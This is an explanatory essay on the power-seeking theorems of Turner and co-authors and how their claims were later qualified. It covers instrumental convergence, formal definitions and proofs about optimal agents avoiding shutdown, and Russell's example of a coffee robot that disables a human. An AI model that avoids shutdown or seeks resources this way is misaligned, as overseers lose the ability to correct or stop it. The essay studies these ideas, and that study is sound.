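# The power-seeking theorems and their authors' later corrections

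## What were the power-seeking theorems meant to settle?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about ideal decision-makers in small, simplified worlds. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli published them in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Roughly, the theorems show that in certain environments, for most of the goals one could write down, the best strategy is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Many people described this as a proof that artificial intelligence (AI) will seek power. Turner has since said publicly that the theorems don't prove this, as have his co-authors to some extent. The theorems came out of an older argument that had until then been made almost entirely in words and thought experiments.

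### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The paper held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, keep their goals from being modified and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to live. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew understood this argument easily, while some very smart people kept arguing against it.

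In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully and gave it its lasting name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people want money for what it buys. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the plainest example, since an agent with a goal about the future will usually do better at it if it still exists. Resources are another, since matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as it had no better use for them.

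Bostrom qualified this claim considerably. An agent may not find resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to make them useful or faces rivals as strong as itself. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. Most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

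The weak spot is the phrase "wide range". Bostrom did not say how wide, or how one would measure it.

### The reply, and the debate of 2019

Some prominent researchers thought the argument read human nature into machines. The best-known statement of this view came from Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. Intelligence, they wrote, is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. They argued that natural selection gave animals their goals, chiefly survival, whereas AI systems never went through it and so never needed a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary and whose females do not seek dominance, and to female Asian elephants,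 which cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They suspected that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This objection mostly doesn't answer Bostrom. He began by warning against anthropomorphism and granted that an AI might not value its own survival for its own sake, but claimed that survival would still be useful to it. The orangutans are better evidence than the point about evolution, since they at least show that a clever animal can get by without trying to control everything.

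The argument continued in a public comment thread under LeCun's link to the article. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave a toy example in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

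LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave out safeguards or a way to change the objective later. Zador objected to the word "best", arguing that attacking people invites retaliation. Zador guessed that the situations in which it is the optimal plan were close to "a set of measure 0", meaning vanishingly rare. Russell answered that the claim was about the little world he had defined, where the conclusion follows by simple calculation.

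Russell was plainly right about that, but Zador's remark was more interesting because it turned the dispute into a question about frequency. One can always build a toy world in which an ideal agent resists shutdown. The important questions are how common such worlds are and how many goals would lead the agent to resist shutdown in each one. In September 2019, neither side had a good way to answer them.

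### The paper

Turner, at Oregon State University, had spent that summer looking for a proof of instrumental convergence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had published a formal model in 2016, but it assumed that the agent's goals depend on resources. Turner dropped this assumption, calling it a big one in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post accompanying the new work. Turner wanted to start with only situations and goals and see whether anything like power-seeking emerged.

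The first version, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), went up on the preprint server arXiv on 3 December 2019, less than ten weeks after the Scientific American article. Turner, then the sole author, cited the sceptics and called their positions "contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". The paper opens with the example of someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible. That person will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport, wherever the point is.

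By 2021 the paper had four more authors, a new title and a more restrained tone. In the abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave each camp one sentence and offered their theory "to clarify this discussion". NeurIPS accepted it as a spotlight paper, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. Turner, Shah and Critch had support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, so they were closer to one side of the dispute. The preprint, first posted in 2019, went through ten versions, the last dated 28 January 2023.

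### The terms, by way of a day out

The theorems use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A small example can illustrate all of these terms.

In a simple example, a traveller with a free day starts at home and can walk to a café or a railway station. Trains run from the station to a beach and a museum. A traveller who reaches the café, the beach or the museum has to stay there.

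Each place is a *state*, and each choice of where to go next is an *action*. The complete map of states and actions, including the chance that each action leads from one state to another, is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Every action in this example works for certain, but an MDP could also include a beach train that breaks down one time in ten and leaves the traveller at the station. The theorems concern MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Two features of the model matter later. The traveller always knows the current state exactly, and what happens next depends only on that state and the action chosen, not on how the traveller got there.

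A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. Only home and the station offer a real choice here, with two options each, which makes four policies. (Two of them differ only in which train the traveller would take from a station the traveller never visits.)

A *reward function* gives each state a number. Say the café is worth 0.6 for every hour spent there, the beach 1, the museum 0.3, and home and the station nothing. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count: one multiplies a reward that arrives n hours from now by γ to the power n. Assume also that the day never ends. Walking straight to the café then yields

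0.6γ + 0.6γ² + 0.6γ³ + … = 0.6γ / (1 − γ).

Going to the beach means one worthless hour at the station first, and yields

γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ² / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.5, the café comes to 0.6 and the beach to 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the café comes to 5.4 and the beach to 8.1. The two are equal at γ = 0.6. An *optimal policy* gets the highest possible total for a given reward function and discount rate. An impatient traveller's optimal policy therefore goes to the café, while that of a patient traveller with the same tastes takes the train to the beach.

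If the café is relabelled "switched off", the map and the arithmetic stay the same, but the example becomes a crude model of shutdown, in which one branch ends all further choice and the other keeps two destinations available. Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" can also be made countable by keeping the map fixed, repeatedly changing the numbers on the places, and recording how often the optimal policy heads for the station. The theorems answer this kind of question for much more general maps and with a formal definition of power.

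### Optimal policies and learned ones

The theorems are about optimal policies and do not model training. Once the map, the rewards and the discount rate are fixed, an optimal policy exists whether or not anyone ever finds it, just as a city has a tallest inhabitant even if nobody has measured everyone.

A learned policy depends on how it was learned, and it may not be optimal. Suppose a newcomer to the town has no map, tries the café on the first morning, likes it well enough and keeps going back out of habit. The newcomer's policy is "café", although at γ = 0.9 the beach would be worth 50% more. The learning methods behind modern AI are far more capable, but the same point applies. An algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system, and the outcome depends on what the system happened to try and how the adjusting works. LeCun had raised a similar point in the 2019 thread, objecting that existing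 systems are first trained on an objective and then carry out their task without using it. His objection got little attention at the time.

The gap between an ideal agent and one that has to learn can change which choice looks powerful. In an appendix to the finished paper, Turner and the co-authors described an environment with ten to the power of ten billion actions. From the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions go to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but only one action leads to the first and one to the second, while all the others lead to the third. Going right therefore keeps more options open for an ideal agent. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon know both destinations on the left but will almost certainly never find more than one on the right, so the left is better for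 that agent. Turner and the co-authors compare this to a lottery, where some policy has a person buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the person has the power to win.

The distinction was in the paper from early on, including in the main text. Turner and his co-authors cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, even superhuman ones, and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They expected the key conclusions to generalise anyway, because the field of reinforcement learning aims to push learned policies toward optimality. This was a reasonable guess in 2021, but no theorem supported it, and most of the paper's relevance to actual AI systems depended on it. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) wrote that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

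Turner and colleagues updated the final preprint to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies". They also changed "the objectives we specify for them" in the abstract to "their objectives", presumably because a trained system can pursue something other than what its designer specifies. On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describing it as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). The authors' later qualifications concern the assumption that agents act optimally, the choice of which reward functions and environments to count, and the relevance of the results to trained agents.

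## What exactly do the theorems prove?

The theorems compare states by how much an agent could achieve from them, and actions by how many reward functions make them optimal. Both comparisons need definitions. The word "most" also needs one, because there are infinitely many reward functions.

Turner has often explained the results with an example about sweets. An agent begins at Start and can go to Candy, where it stays for ever, or to Wait. From Wait it goes to either Chocolate or Hug (a hug from a friend) and stays there for ever. The map is the same as in the day-out example, with Candy in place of the café and Wait in place of the station.

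### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and the co-authors adopted a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To make this measurable, they let reward functions stand for goals and defined the POWER of a state s at discount rate γ as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a random reward function drawn from a distribution D, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s. V∗(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s onwards. E is the average over reward functions in D, weighted by their probability. The formula therefore measures how well an agent starting at s could do, on average, across random goals.

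The rest of the formula converts V∗ into a weighted average of the rewards after the current state. V∗ includes R(s), the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control it. The remaining rewards start one step later, so they all carry a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … then add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

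Candy is the easiest state to check. An agent there collects R(Candy) forever, so V∗ = R(Candy)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(Candy) leaves γR(Candy)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(Candy). The POWER of Candy is therefore the average reward of Candy.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). Candy offers no choice, so its POWER is 1/2. Wait lets the agent pick the better of two end states, so its POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate. The POWER of Start depends on the agent's patience. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters and the agent picks the better of Candy and Wait, which gives 2/3. If γ is close to 1, the agent picks the best of three end states, which gives 3/4.

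POWER cannot exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over reward functions. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in whichever state it reaches. Turner and his co-authors also proved that if two states lead to each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, then, large changes in POWER come from steps that it can't quickly reverse.

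An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. This definition compares two actions at one moment. Waiting seeks more POWER than going to Candy because it leads to a state with POWER 2/3 rather than 1/2. But if the agent then moves on to Chocolate, its POWER drops to 1/2. Optimal agents generally don't hold on to POWER for ever, but use it up to reach their goals, much as people save money and then spend it.

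All of these figures depend on the distribution D. If D always gives Candy a reward of 1 and every other state 0, Candy has a POWER of 1 and Wait has a POWER of 0. For any state where the agent can stay, one can choose a distribution that gives that state the maximum POWER, even if the state represents being switched off.

### How often an action is optimal

The *optimality probability* of an action a at state s is the chance that a reward function drawn at random from D has at least one optimal policy that takes a at s. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal, so the probabilities at a state can add up to more than 1.

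In the candy example it is possible to work this out exactly. After the same scaling as in the POWER formula, going to Candy is worth R(Candy), and waiting is worth

(1 − γ) × R(Wait) + γ × (the higher of R(Chocolate) and R(Hug)).

If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that R(Candy) is below a given number in that range equals that number. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average value of waiting, which is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3, or 1/2 + γ/6.

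When the future hardly counts, waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions, because the agent only compares the reward at Candy with the reward at Wait, and each is equally likely to be higher. When the future counts fully, waiting is optimal for 2/3 of them, because two of the three end states are reached through Wait.

### Counting permutations

The uniform distribution simplifies the calculations, but nobody chooses reward functions by sampling from it. Early versions of the paper assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner later found a counting method that doesn't need this assumption.

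The method starts from any single reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards. The set of all the resulting versions is the *orbit* of the reward function. Suppose one of the three end states has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, the three permutations look like this:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first action |
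|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Go to Candy |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Waiting does better under two of these three reward functions, and the other action does better under one. The full orbit has five members, because the 1 could also be assigned to Start or Wait. The agent can't stay in either state, so in those two cases its long-run average reward is 0 whatever it does. The two actions tie, and the count remains 2 to 1.

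The result also holds when the rewards aren't just zeros and ones. The rewards from the day out (1, 0.6 and 0.3) can be arranged on the end states in six ways. The 1 is on Candy in two of these arrangements and behind Wait in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same proportion.

The paper uses this kind of vote to define "at least as great for most". Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution D, such as the POWER of two states or the optimality probabilities of two actions. Then f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂ if, for every D in the class under consideration,

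the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) is at least the number with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

The orbit of a distribution works like that of a reward function, with each member swapping which states get which rewards. The definition also covers single reward functions, because D can put all its probability on one.

This definition differs from the everyday meaning of "most" in two ways. It is weaker because equal counts are enough. Permutations that produce a tie aren't counted for either side, so a reward function that gives every state the same reward satisfies the definition with a count of zero on each side. It is also stricter because the inequality has to hold in every orbit separately. A large overall majority wouldn't be enough if the inequality failed in even one orbit.

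The second part of each main theorem gives a condition under which the reverse relation fails. That rules out a tie in every orbit, but it doesn't guarantee a clear majority in every orbit. The proofs establish a strict inequality when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bounded, continuous distribution.

The 2021 theorems therefore guarantee only half of the votes that aren't ties. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes stronger lower bounds showing that the proportion rises with the amount of power at stake. In the average-reward case, if the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is at least as good in n/(n + 1) of every orbit. The candy example has n = 2, which again gives 2/3.

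The theorems also compare only two things at a time. If state X has more POWER than Y in most of an orbit, and Y has more than Z in most of it, the order X, Y, Z still may not hold in most of the orbit, because different permutations may supply the two majorities. Turner and his co-authors pointed this out in a footnote.

### Keeping options open

In the claim that one state offers "more options" than another, an option is a list of how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. For example, if the agent goes from Start to Candy and stays there, the list has 1 for Start, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) for Candy, and 0 for every other state. The value of a policy is the sum of each entry in its list times the reward of that state. Each policy produces such a list, and F(s) is the set of all the lists available from s.

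The paper calls a list *non-dominated* if it is strictly the best one for at least one reward function at some discount rate, and *dominated* otherwise. For example, suppose an agent can stay at either of two neighbouring states. Moving back and forth between them for ever is dominated, because its value is a weighted average of the values of staying put and moving to the other state for good, so it can't be strictly better than both.

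One set of lists *contains a copy* of a second set if swapping some states in pairs turns every list in the second set into a list in the first. The theorems rely on this symmetry.

**Proposition 6.6** concerns POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

A state s with more options than another state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. If s also has a non-dominated option outside its copy of the other state's options, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

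The paper's running example contains two small regions that illustrate this. In the left region, an agent at state A can stay there or alternate between A and its neighbour B, but it can't stay at B. In the right region, an agent at C can stay, alternate between C and D, or move to D and stay there. Swapping A with C and B with D turns each option on the left into one on the right, but staying at D has no match on the left. Under uniform rewards, the POWER of C is 2/3 at every discount rate. The POWER of A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. It falls because an agent at A that would prefer to be at B can only be there every other step, which matters more when the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

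**Proposition 6.9** carries the idea over to actions. Suppose that the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′. Then, for every γ from 0 to 1,

expected POWER after a ≥ₘₒₛₜ expected POWER after a′, and

optimality probability of a ≥ₘₒₛₜ optimality probability of a′.

The POWER inequality requires that a′ never leads back to the starting state. The optimality inequality requires that, from the starting state, the agent can enter the parts of the environment that a and a′ lead to only by taking one of those two actions. As before, the reverse relations fail if there is an extra non-dominated option after a.

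The proof is simple. Suppose that candy is behind a shop counter, so the agent has to go to Counter before it can reach Candy. The routes are now the same length. Let a, b and c be the values of the routes to Candy, Chocolate and Hug. Take any reward function for which going to the counter is strictly better than waiting, so that a is greater than both b and c. Now swap the rewards of Counter and Wait, and those of Candy and Chocolate. The route to Chocolate is now worth a and the route to Candy is worth b, so waiting is strictly better.

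Every reward function that favours the counter therefore has a partner that favours waiting. No two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. So within each orbit, at least as many permutations favour waiting as favour the counter. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the single route to Candy can't be swapped with both routes behind Wait.

The same trick works for POWER, with averages in place of single values. Suppose s has more options than s′ but has less POWER under some distribution D. Let D′ be the distribution after the swap. Then

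POWER of s′ under D′ ≤ POWER of s under D < POWER of s′ under D ≤ POWER of s under D′.

The middle inequality is the assumption. The outer two hold because an agent at s can copy whatever an agent at s′ would have done before the swap. Together, the three inequalities imply that s has more POWER than s′ under D′.

The requirement that one set contains a copy of the other is strict, and the original candy example fails it. Without the counter, Candy is one step closer than Chocolate, so no swap of states can turn one route into the other. The theorem's conclusion fails too. If γ = 0.5 and the five states have the rewards 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0 in some order, going to Candy is better in 32 of the 60 different arrangements and waiting is better in 28. Yet under the uniform distribution at the same discount rate, waiting is optimal about 58% of the time. So a tendency can hold on average over a natural-looking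 distribution and still fail the paper's test for "most".

### Average reward and shutdown

The paper's most general results avoid the problem of timing by considering only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends on the share of its time that an agent spends in each state in the long run, not on how long it takes to get there or what it collects on the way. The paper calls a list of these shares a *recurrent state distribution*. Examples are "candy for ever" and "half the time at A and half at B".

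**Theorem 6.13** compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D₁ and D₂, that the agent can bring about from its starting state. Suppose that D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and that the outcomes under comparison share no states with any other non-dominated outcome. Then

probability that an outcome in D₁ is average-optimal ≥ₘₒₛₜ probability that an outcome in D₂ is average-optimal.

Under this theorem, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. The proof again swaps the rewards of the two sets. The condition about shared states ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of any other outcome. In the candy example, D₁ consists of Chocolate and Hug and D₂ consists of Candy, so the theorem applies even without the counter.

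Proposition 6.12 is a companion result about POWER. If the long-run outcomes available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then POWER(s, 1) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, 1).

**Corollary 6.14** is the result behind the claims about shutdown. Suppose that the agent can reach a state x for certain and stay there, and that it can do the same with at least one other state. Then

probability that some outcome other than staying at x is average-optimal ≥ₘₒₛₜ probability that staying at x is average-optimal.

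If there is also a third state where the agent can stay, the reverse relation fails. The proof starts with a reward function for which x is the best state to end up in, then swaps the reward of x with that of another state where the agent can stay.

This result needs very little symmetry, since swapping two single states is enough. Because it assumes so little, it proves only that no single state is likely to be the best of all. If an agent has to choose among eleven end states with different rewards, any particular one has the highest reward in one of every eleven arrangements of those rewards. This is equally true of an end state where a robot makes tea forever and one where it is switched off.

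The corollary doesn't imply that a robot avoids the middle of a room, because a robot that doesn't want to spend eternity there may still walk through it. Shutdown is different if it is a *terminal state*, one that the agent can never leave, because the agent can then avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and his co-authors conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where shutdown is terminal.

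"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, as an example. It keeps the rules of the game but drops the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. In the position it discusses, a ghost immediately kills the player if he goes left, and the game then freezes on its final screen. Going in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. By corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions involved don't resemble the real score.

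This result is about avoiding immediate death. Each "game over" state shows the final position of the game, so dying later elsewhere in the maze counts as a different outcome, and for some reward functions it will be the best one. In one noughts and crosses position, for example, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five other final boards within reach. For uniform rewards and a fully patient agent, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. The agent tends to prolong the game, but the game still ends a few moves later.

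*From single choice to successive choices*, another researcher's commentary on the theorems, notes that the result about having more options holds for all distributions only when the agent maximises average reward. Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate but requires a much stricter symmetry. POWER is continuous in γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper doesn't prove a similar extension for the optimality results and leaves it to future work.

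The theorems also don't cover resource acquisition, which was a large part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. The paper only conjectures that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER without usually being the best one. Turner illustrated this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post from December 2019, with a simple story that Shah, later a co-author, had suggested.

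Suppose a school-leaver can go to college, which leads to two possible careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. Only the careers carry any reward, each career's reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the school-leaver is very patient.

Trade school has more POWER, because all three careers are still available from there. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 3/4, the average of the best of three random numbers. College leaves two careers, so its POWER is 2/3. But trade school is the better first step only if the third career is the best one, which happens 1/3 of the time. In the other 2/3 of cases the school-leaver does better by going straight to college, since trade school would only delay the career. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has a counterexample with the same four numbers:

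| | Higher-POWER action | Lower-POWER action |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Optimality probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two measures can give different results because POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state if it were already there, while optimality probability measures how often the agent would choose to go there. Trade school scores well on POWER partly because it allows a later switch to college, but someone who wants a college career would go straight to college.

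Counting permutations doesn't solve this problem. The appendix also proves that the higher-POWER action in its example has at least as much POWER for most distributions, but that action doesn't tend to be optimal in the same sense of "most".

Shah and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy had noticed that Turner's first interpretation of the results overlooked this problem. In the 2019 post, Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents simply head for the most powerful states. The optimal course depends on where the agent starts, and a powerful state may be too far out of the way. Turner therefore softened the wording of the earlier blog post, weeks after the first version of the paper appeared. Turner's thesis also includes the counterexample, in an appendix section on POWER as a detour.

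The theorems can still link POWER and optimality when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the outcomes after one action contain a copy of those after the other. The action with the larger set then tends both to seek POWER (proposition 6.12) and to be average-optimal (theorem 6.13). The choice between candy and waiting meets these conditions, but the choice of school doesn't, because the college careers are available after either choice.

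Turner and his co-authors think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. This is plausible, but they did not prove it.

### The conditions

The theorems hold under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP, and the reward depends only on the current state.
- The agent always knows its current state (full observability).
- The agent follows an optimal policy. For theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14, this means a policy that maximises average reward. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions.
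- The environment has the right symmetry. Regular environments often do: if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three matching sets. Irregular chance events can spoil the match, since a gamble that ends in one place nine times out of ten has a copy only if another gamble has exactly the same odds.
- Every permutation of a reward function counts equally, however likely or unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

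## How did the result come to be summarised as "AI will seek power"?

A summary short enough to repeat can't include all of those conditions, so anyone who retold the result had to leave some out. Turner and his co-authors also left some out when they described their own work, and they didn't always keep the same ones.

### Caution and confidence in the paper

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cautions in its conclusion that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. It adds that many real-world tasks are only partly observable. Turner and his co-authors also acknowledged that nobody yet understands when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

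The same paper contains stronger claims. Besides expecting the key conclusions to generalise, Turner and his co-authors treated optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise the behaviour of highly intelligent agents. They also wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them. In the conclusion, just before the caution, they wrote that seeking control "will often involve resisting shutdown, and perhaps monopolizing resources".

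The authors' claim about deactivation goes further than corollary 6.14, which shows only that staying switched off for ever is rarely the best available outcome. An agent in the model avoids that outcome by taking a different path through the map, and whether that path involves stopping a person depends on the map. The claim follows if the agent can stay on only by disabling the off switch, but if people switch it off only in one room, it just has to stay out of that room.

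Earlier drafts were much bolder. In one, Turner offered theorem 49 as an answer to the public debate: "yes, optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources", and they would generally avoid deactivation too. In the conclusion, Turner used the word "malign" to describe how most optimal, farsighted agents would behave in the real world.

Theorem 49 compared groups of possible futures by how much each contributed to the agent's POWER. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and one next step contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, an optimal policy is at least 50 times as likely to take the first. The theorem did not establish how much POWER any real choice contributes. Turner suggested, based on familiarity with the mathematics, that shutdown's contribution was tiny. There was even less support for "malign", since the theorem did not require the environment to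 contain anyone the agent could harm.

The version published at NeurIPS no longer included these claims. A milder one remained in an intermediate draft, where the authors wrote that they believed their results suggested that "in general, reward functions are best optimized by seeking power". The warning about mathematical proof came directly after it.

The abstract that NeurIPS published for *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes the theorems fairly, and mentions MDPs, "certain environmental symmetries" and "most reward functions". But it presents them as a contribution to the dispute over AI and doesn't warn that a trained agent may not follow an optimal policy. The title keeps "optimal policies" and "tend to", but leaves out the reward functions and the environments and doesn't mark "power" as a technical term.

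Many people probably knew the work mainly through its title and abstract, because the rest is difficult. The main text of the finished paper has 22 numbered definitions. One reader who knew the informal argument well reported spending hours on an earlier version without understanding it. Turner replied that most people had understood the important parts, and that the paper had since changed almost beyond recognition.

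Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, a critic urged people not to cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. The critic worried that the title could give that impression, and thought an influential sceptic had already mistaken an early version for a formalisation of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Turner agreed with the advice but thought it no longer needed repeating, because the paper now hedged its claims more carefully than most. That was true of the body of the paper, but the title could still give the wrong impression.

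### The forum post and the podcast

Turner's blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, has a more cautious title than the paper, since it includes both "often" and "in MDPs". Near the end of the post, Turner listed what the results did not cover. Besides the technical conditions, Turner noted that the results did not prove that seeking POWER is bad for other agents or hard to discourage.

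The rest of the post is worded more loosely. Turner defined "most agents do X" as shorthand for "X has relatively large optimality probability". Under this definition, "most agents avoid the ghosts" in Pac-Man is a reasonable statement about optimal play under random reward functions. A reader who doesn't know the definition will take "most agents" to mean most of the AI systems that people build.

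Straight after the list of limits, Turner argued that there was still an important lesson. Suppose you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up your computer and kill you. Even if you never type random strings, you would wait to start work on your thesis until you understood what made the computer explode.

This is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the thesis is dangerous. Because the exploding computer comes last, readers may well forget the list before it.

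About a year after the first version of the post, Turner tried to fix some of the vocabulary by proposing to replace "instrumental convergence" with "robust instrumentality". His co-author Andrew Critch had asked what was converging, since optimal policies don't approach anything. The new term didn't catch on, and Turner went back to the old one.

Turner gave the frankest early caveat in September 2021 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research. He said the paper by itself shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because it assumed full observability and dealt with optimal policies, which he called "pretty unrealistic in real world settings". This warning is stronger than the one in the paper. A theorem that doesn't prove a claim can still be strong evidence for it, but Turner was telling listeners not to change their minds much because of the paper alone.

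In the same conversation, Turner also made claims that went well beyond the paper. He summed up its moral as "agents will tend to prefer to preserve their option value", which leaves out the word "optimal". He also thought that all but a vanishingly small share of real-world objectives would lead to very bad results if an agent maximised them competently. That view relied partly on newer work, including an unpublished result about suboptimal decision-making.

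The interview also showed how much the result about shutdown depends on how the environment is modelled. Filan asked what would happen if Pac-Man always ended on the same "game over" screen, however and whenever the player died. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily favour staying alive. With a single end screen, dying later no longer leads to a different final outcome. Filan suggested that such agents were a bad model of how smart agents would behave, and Turner agreed. He proposed looking instead at agents that discount future rewards only slightly.

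### "Optimal policy" becomes "AI"

The popular sentence "AI will seek power" replaces four technical ideas with everyday ones, most obviously "optimal policy" with "AI". Turner and his co-authors encouraged this change by using "agents" as shorthand for optimal policies and by presenting the theorems as a contribution to a debate about AI. Their final title, however, mentions neither AI nor agents.

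The change matters because an optimal policy and a real system may seek power for different reasons. Early drafts of the paper opened with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers so that it can prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Filan raised a similar case on AXRP, in which a machine is told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, even though the task seems to require a huge number of computers. An agent that already acts optimally doesn't need extra computers to think with, so one of the most familiar reasons for an AI to seek resources doesn't apply to it.

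Turner thought the problem was that the usual models leave out an agent's reasoning about its own thinking, rather than optimality itself. He also expected the same tendencies under many other decision-making rules, such as choosing an option that is good enough. He therefore thought that generalising from optimal policies to other agents was largely justified, but in September 2021 he had no published results to support this.

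### "Most permutations" becomes "most AIs"

In the theorems, "most" refers to permutations of a reward function, whereas a claim about most AIs would be about systems that people have built or are likely to build. A result about most permutations doesn't establish that claim, just as the fact that most rearrangements of the letters in a newspaper article are gibberish gives no reason to expect gibberish in a published article.

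The authors' wording strongly encouraged the misreading. The early draft refers to "most reinforcement learning agents", and the forum post repeatedly refers to "most agents". Turner plainly knew the difference, because the early draft warns that the concern was not that people would build powerful agents with randomly selected goals, but that a randomly chosen reward function would usually encourage bad behaviour. Designers should therefore have a specific reason to trust the one they had in mind. That argument puts the burden of proof on designers but doesn't estimate how many of them would fail.

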